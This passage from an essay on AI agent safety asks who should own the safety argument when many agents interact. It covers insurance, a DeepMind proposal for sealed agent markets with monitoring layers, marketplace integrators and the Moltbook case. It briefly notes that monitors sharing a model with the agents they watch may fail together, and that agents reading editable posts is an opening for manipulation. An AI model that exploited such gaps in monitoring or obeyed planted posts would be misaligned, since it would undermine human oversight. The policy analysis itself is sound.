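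Another workshop, held in August by the Center for AI Safety and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield, led to similar ideas. The newsletter AI Frontiers proposes identities for agents and "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. The cards could partly address the complaint that AI safety cases stop at the release decision. They might also show a developer which other companies' agents its own agents have problems with.

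Insurance is the item on the memo's list most relevant to ownership, because an insurer that must pay for a loss has a reason to demand a safety argument first. Insurers are not yet well placed to demand one. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal from the policy research centre GovAI, insurers are already exposed to losses from agents under existing policies, but mostly don't charge for the risk. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

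In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind would focus safety work mainly on interactions between agents. They worry that a network of limited agents could together become as capable as a general human-level AI without anyone having built one deliberately. Their four proposed layers of protection are market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade in a market cut off from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their outputs before these affected the real world.

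The designer of such a market would be the obvious candidate to own the joint safety case, since the designer sets the rules for every interaction. But a sealed market cannot do much business. The bakery needs real flour, and if a person has to approve every purchase, much of the advantage of using an agent disappears. Tomašev and colleagues allow for partly open markets. They also say that layered defences work well if the layers fail largely independently, which may not be true when the traders and the software monitoring them run on the same model.

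| Proposal | Main actors | Who argues that the agents are safe together |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Depends on the setting | Not assigned, though a shared framework could require joint tests |
| Singapore meeting | Developers, deployers, cloud platforms and evaluators | Shared, with no party named |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Many, still under discussion | Not yet decided |
| Tomašev and colleagues | The designer of the market | Probably the designer, though they do not frame it as a safety case |

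### If everyone shares the duty, will anyone perform it?

The table supports the obvious objection that, under shared ownership, each party will do the part that protects itself and leave the rest to others. The price of flour could rise even if the bakery and the mill both kept every promise they made. Even a shared duty that everyone acknowledges can go badly, as the American exchanges' joint audit trail showed.

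Safety engineers usually name an integrator, who combines the parts and is responsible for whatever the individual contracts don't cover. EUROCONTROL did this for closer aircraft spacing. In the flour market, the marketplace could have the same duty by default. If it found an assumption without a guarantee, such as the one in the last row of the table, it would have to provide the guarantee itself, persuade a participant to provide it, or keep out the agents that depended on the assumption. Most of the work would remain shared, because the bakery and the mill would still have to support their own guarantees.

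Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* also favoured assigning responsibility in advance for each stage of an agent's life, from configuring the model to deploying it. They thought this would let each party put suitable safeguards in place and price its own risk. Settling responsibility beforehand would also avoid some of the difficulty raised by the Accountability Horizon theorem, since nobody would have to work out each party's share of foresight after the harm. But two agents can each pass every stage and still cause harm when they interact, so someone needs to own the harms that the stages don't cover.

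A marketplace has its own interests. If it charges a 5% commission, it earns €20 on a tonne of flour at €400 and about €33 at €652, so it profits from the price spiral it should prevent. It could also use safety as an excuse to exclude agents that compete with its own. An outside reviewer with access to the trading records could deal with both problems. A small marketplace might also be unable to afford the safety work, but several could share the cost of one set of contracts and tests.

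In an open environment, there may be no integrator to take on the duty. It could then fall by default on any organisation that lets its agent interact with unfamiliar agents. The organisation would have to argue that its agent is safe whatever those agents do, which in contract terms means a guarantee with no assumptions about other agents. This is difficult but possible for a customer-service agent that can only look up orders and answer questions, and probably unachievable for one that can spend money, install tools and sign contracts.

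A default owner of this kind would cover what its own agent does, but not the effects of a population of agents. No single owner on Moltbook could have known how many of the other accounts belonged to the same person. The site's operator was in a better position to find out. If the operator had been the default owner, it would have had to explain, before the site opened, why agents could safely read posts that anyone could edit.
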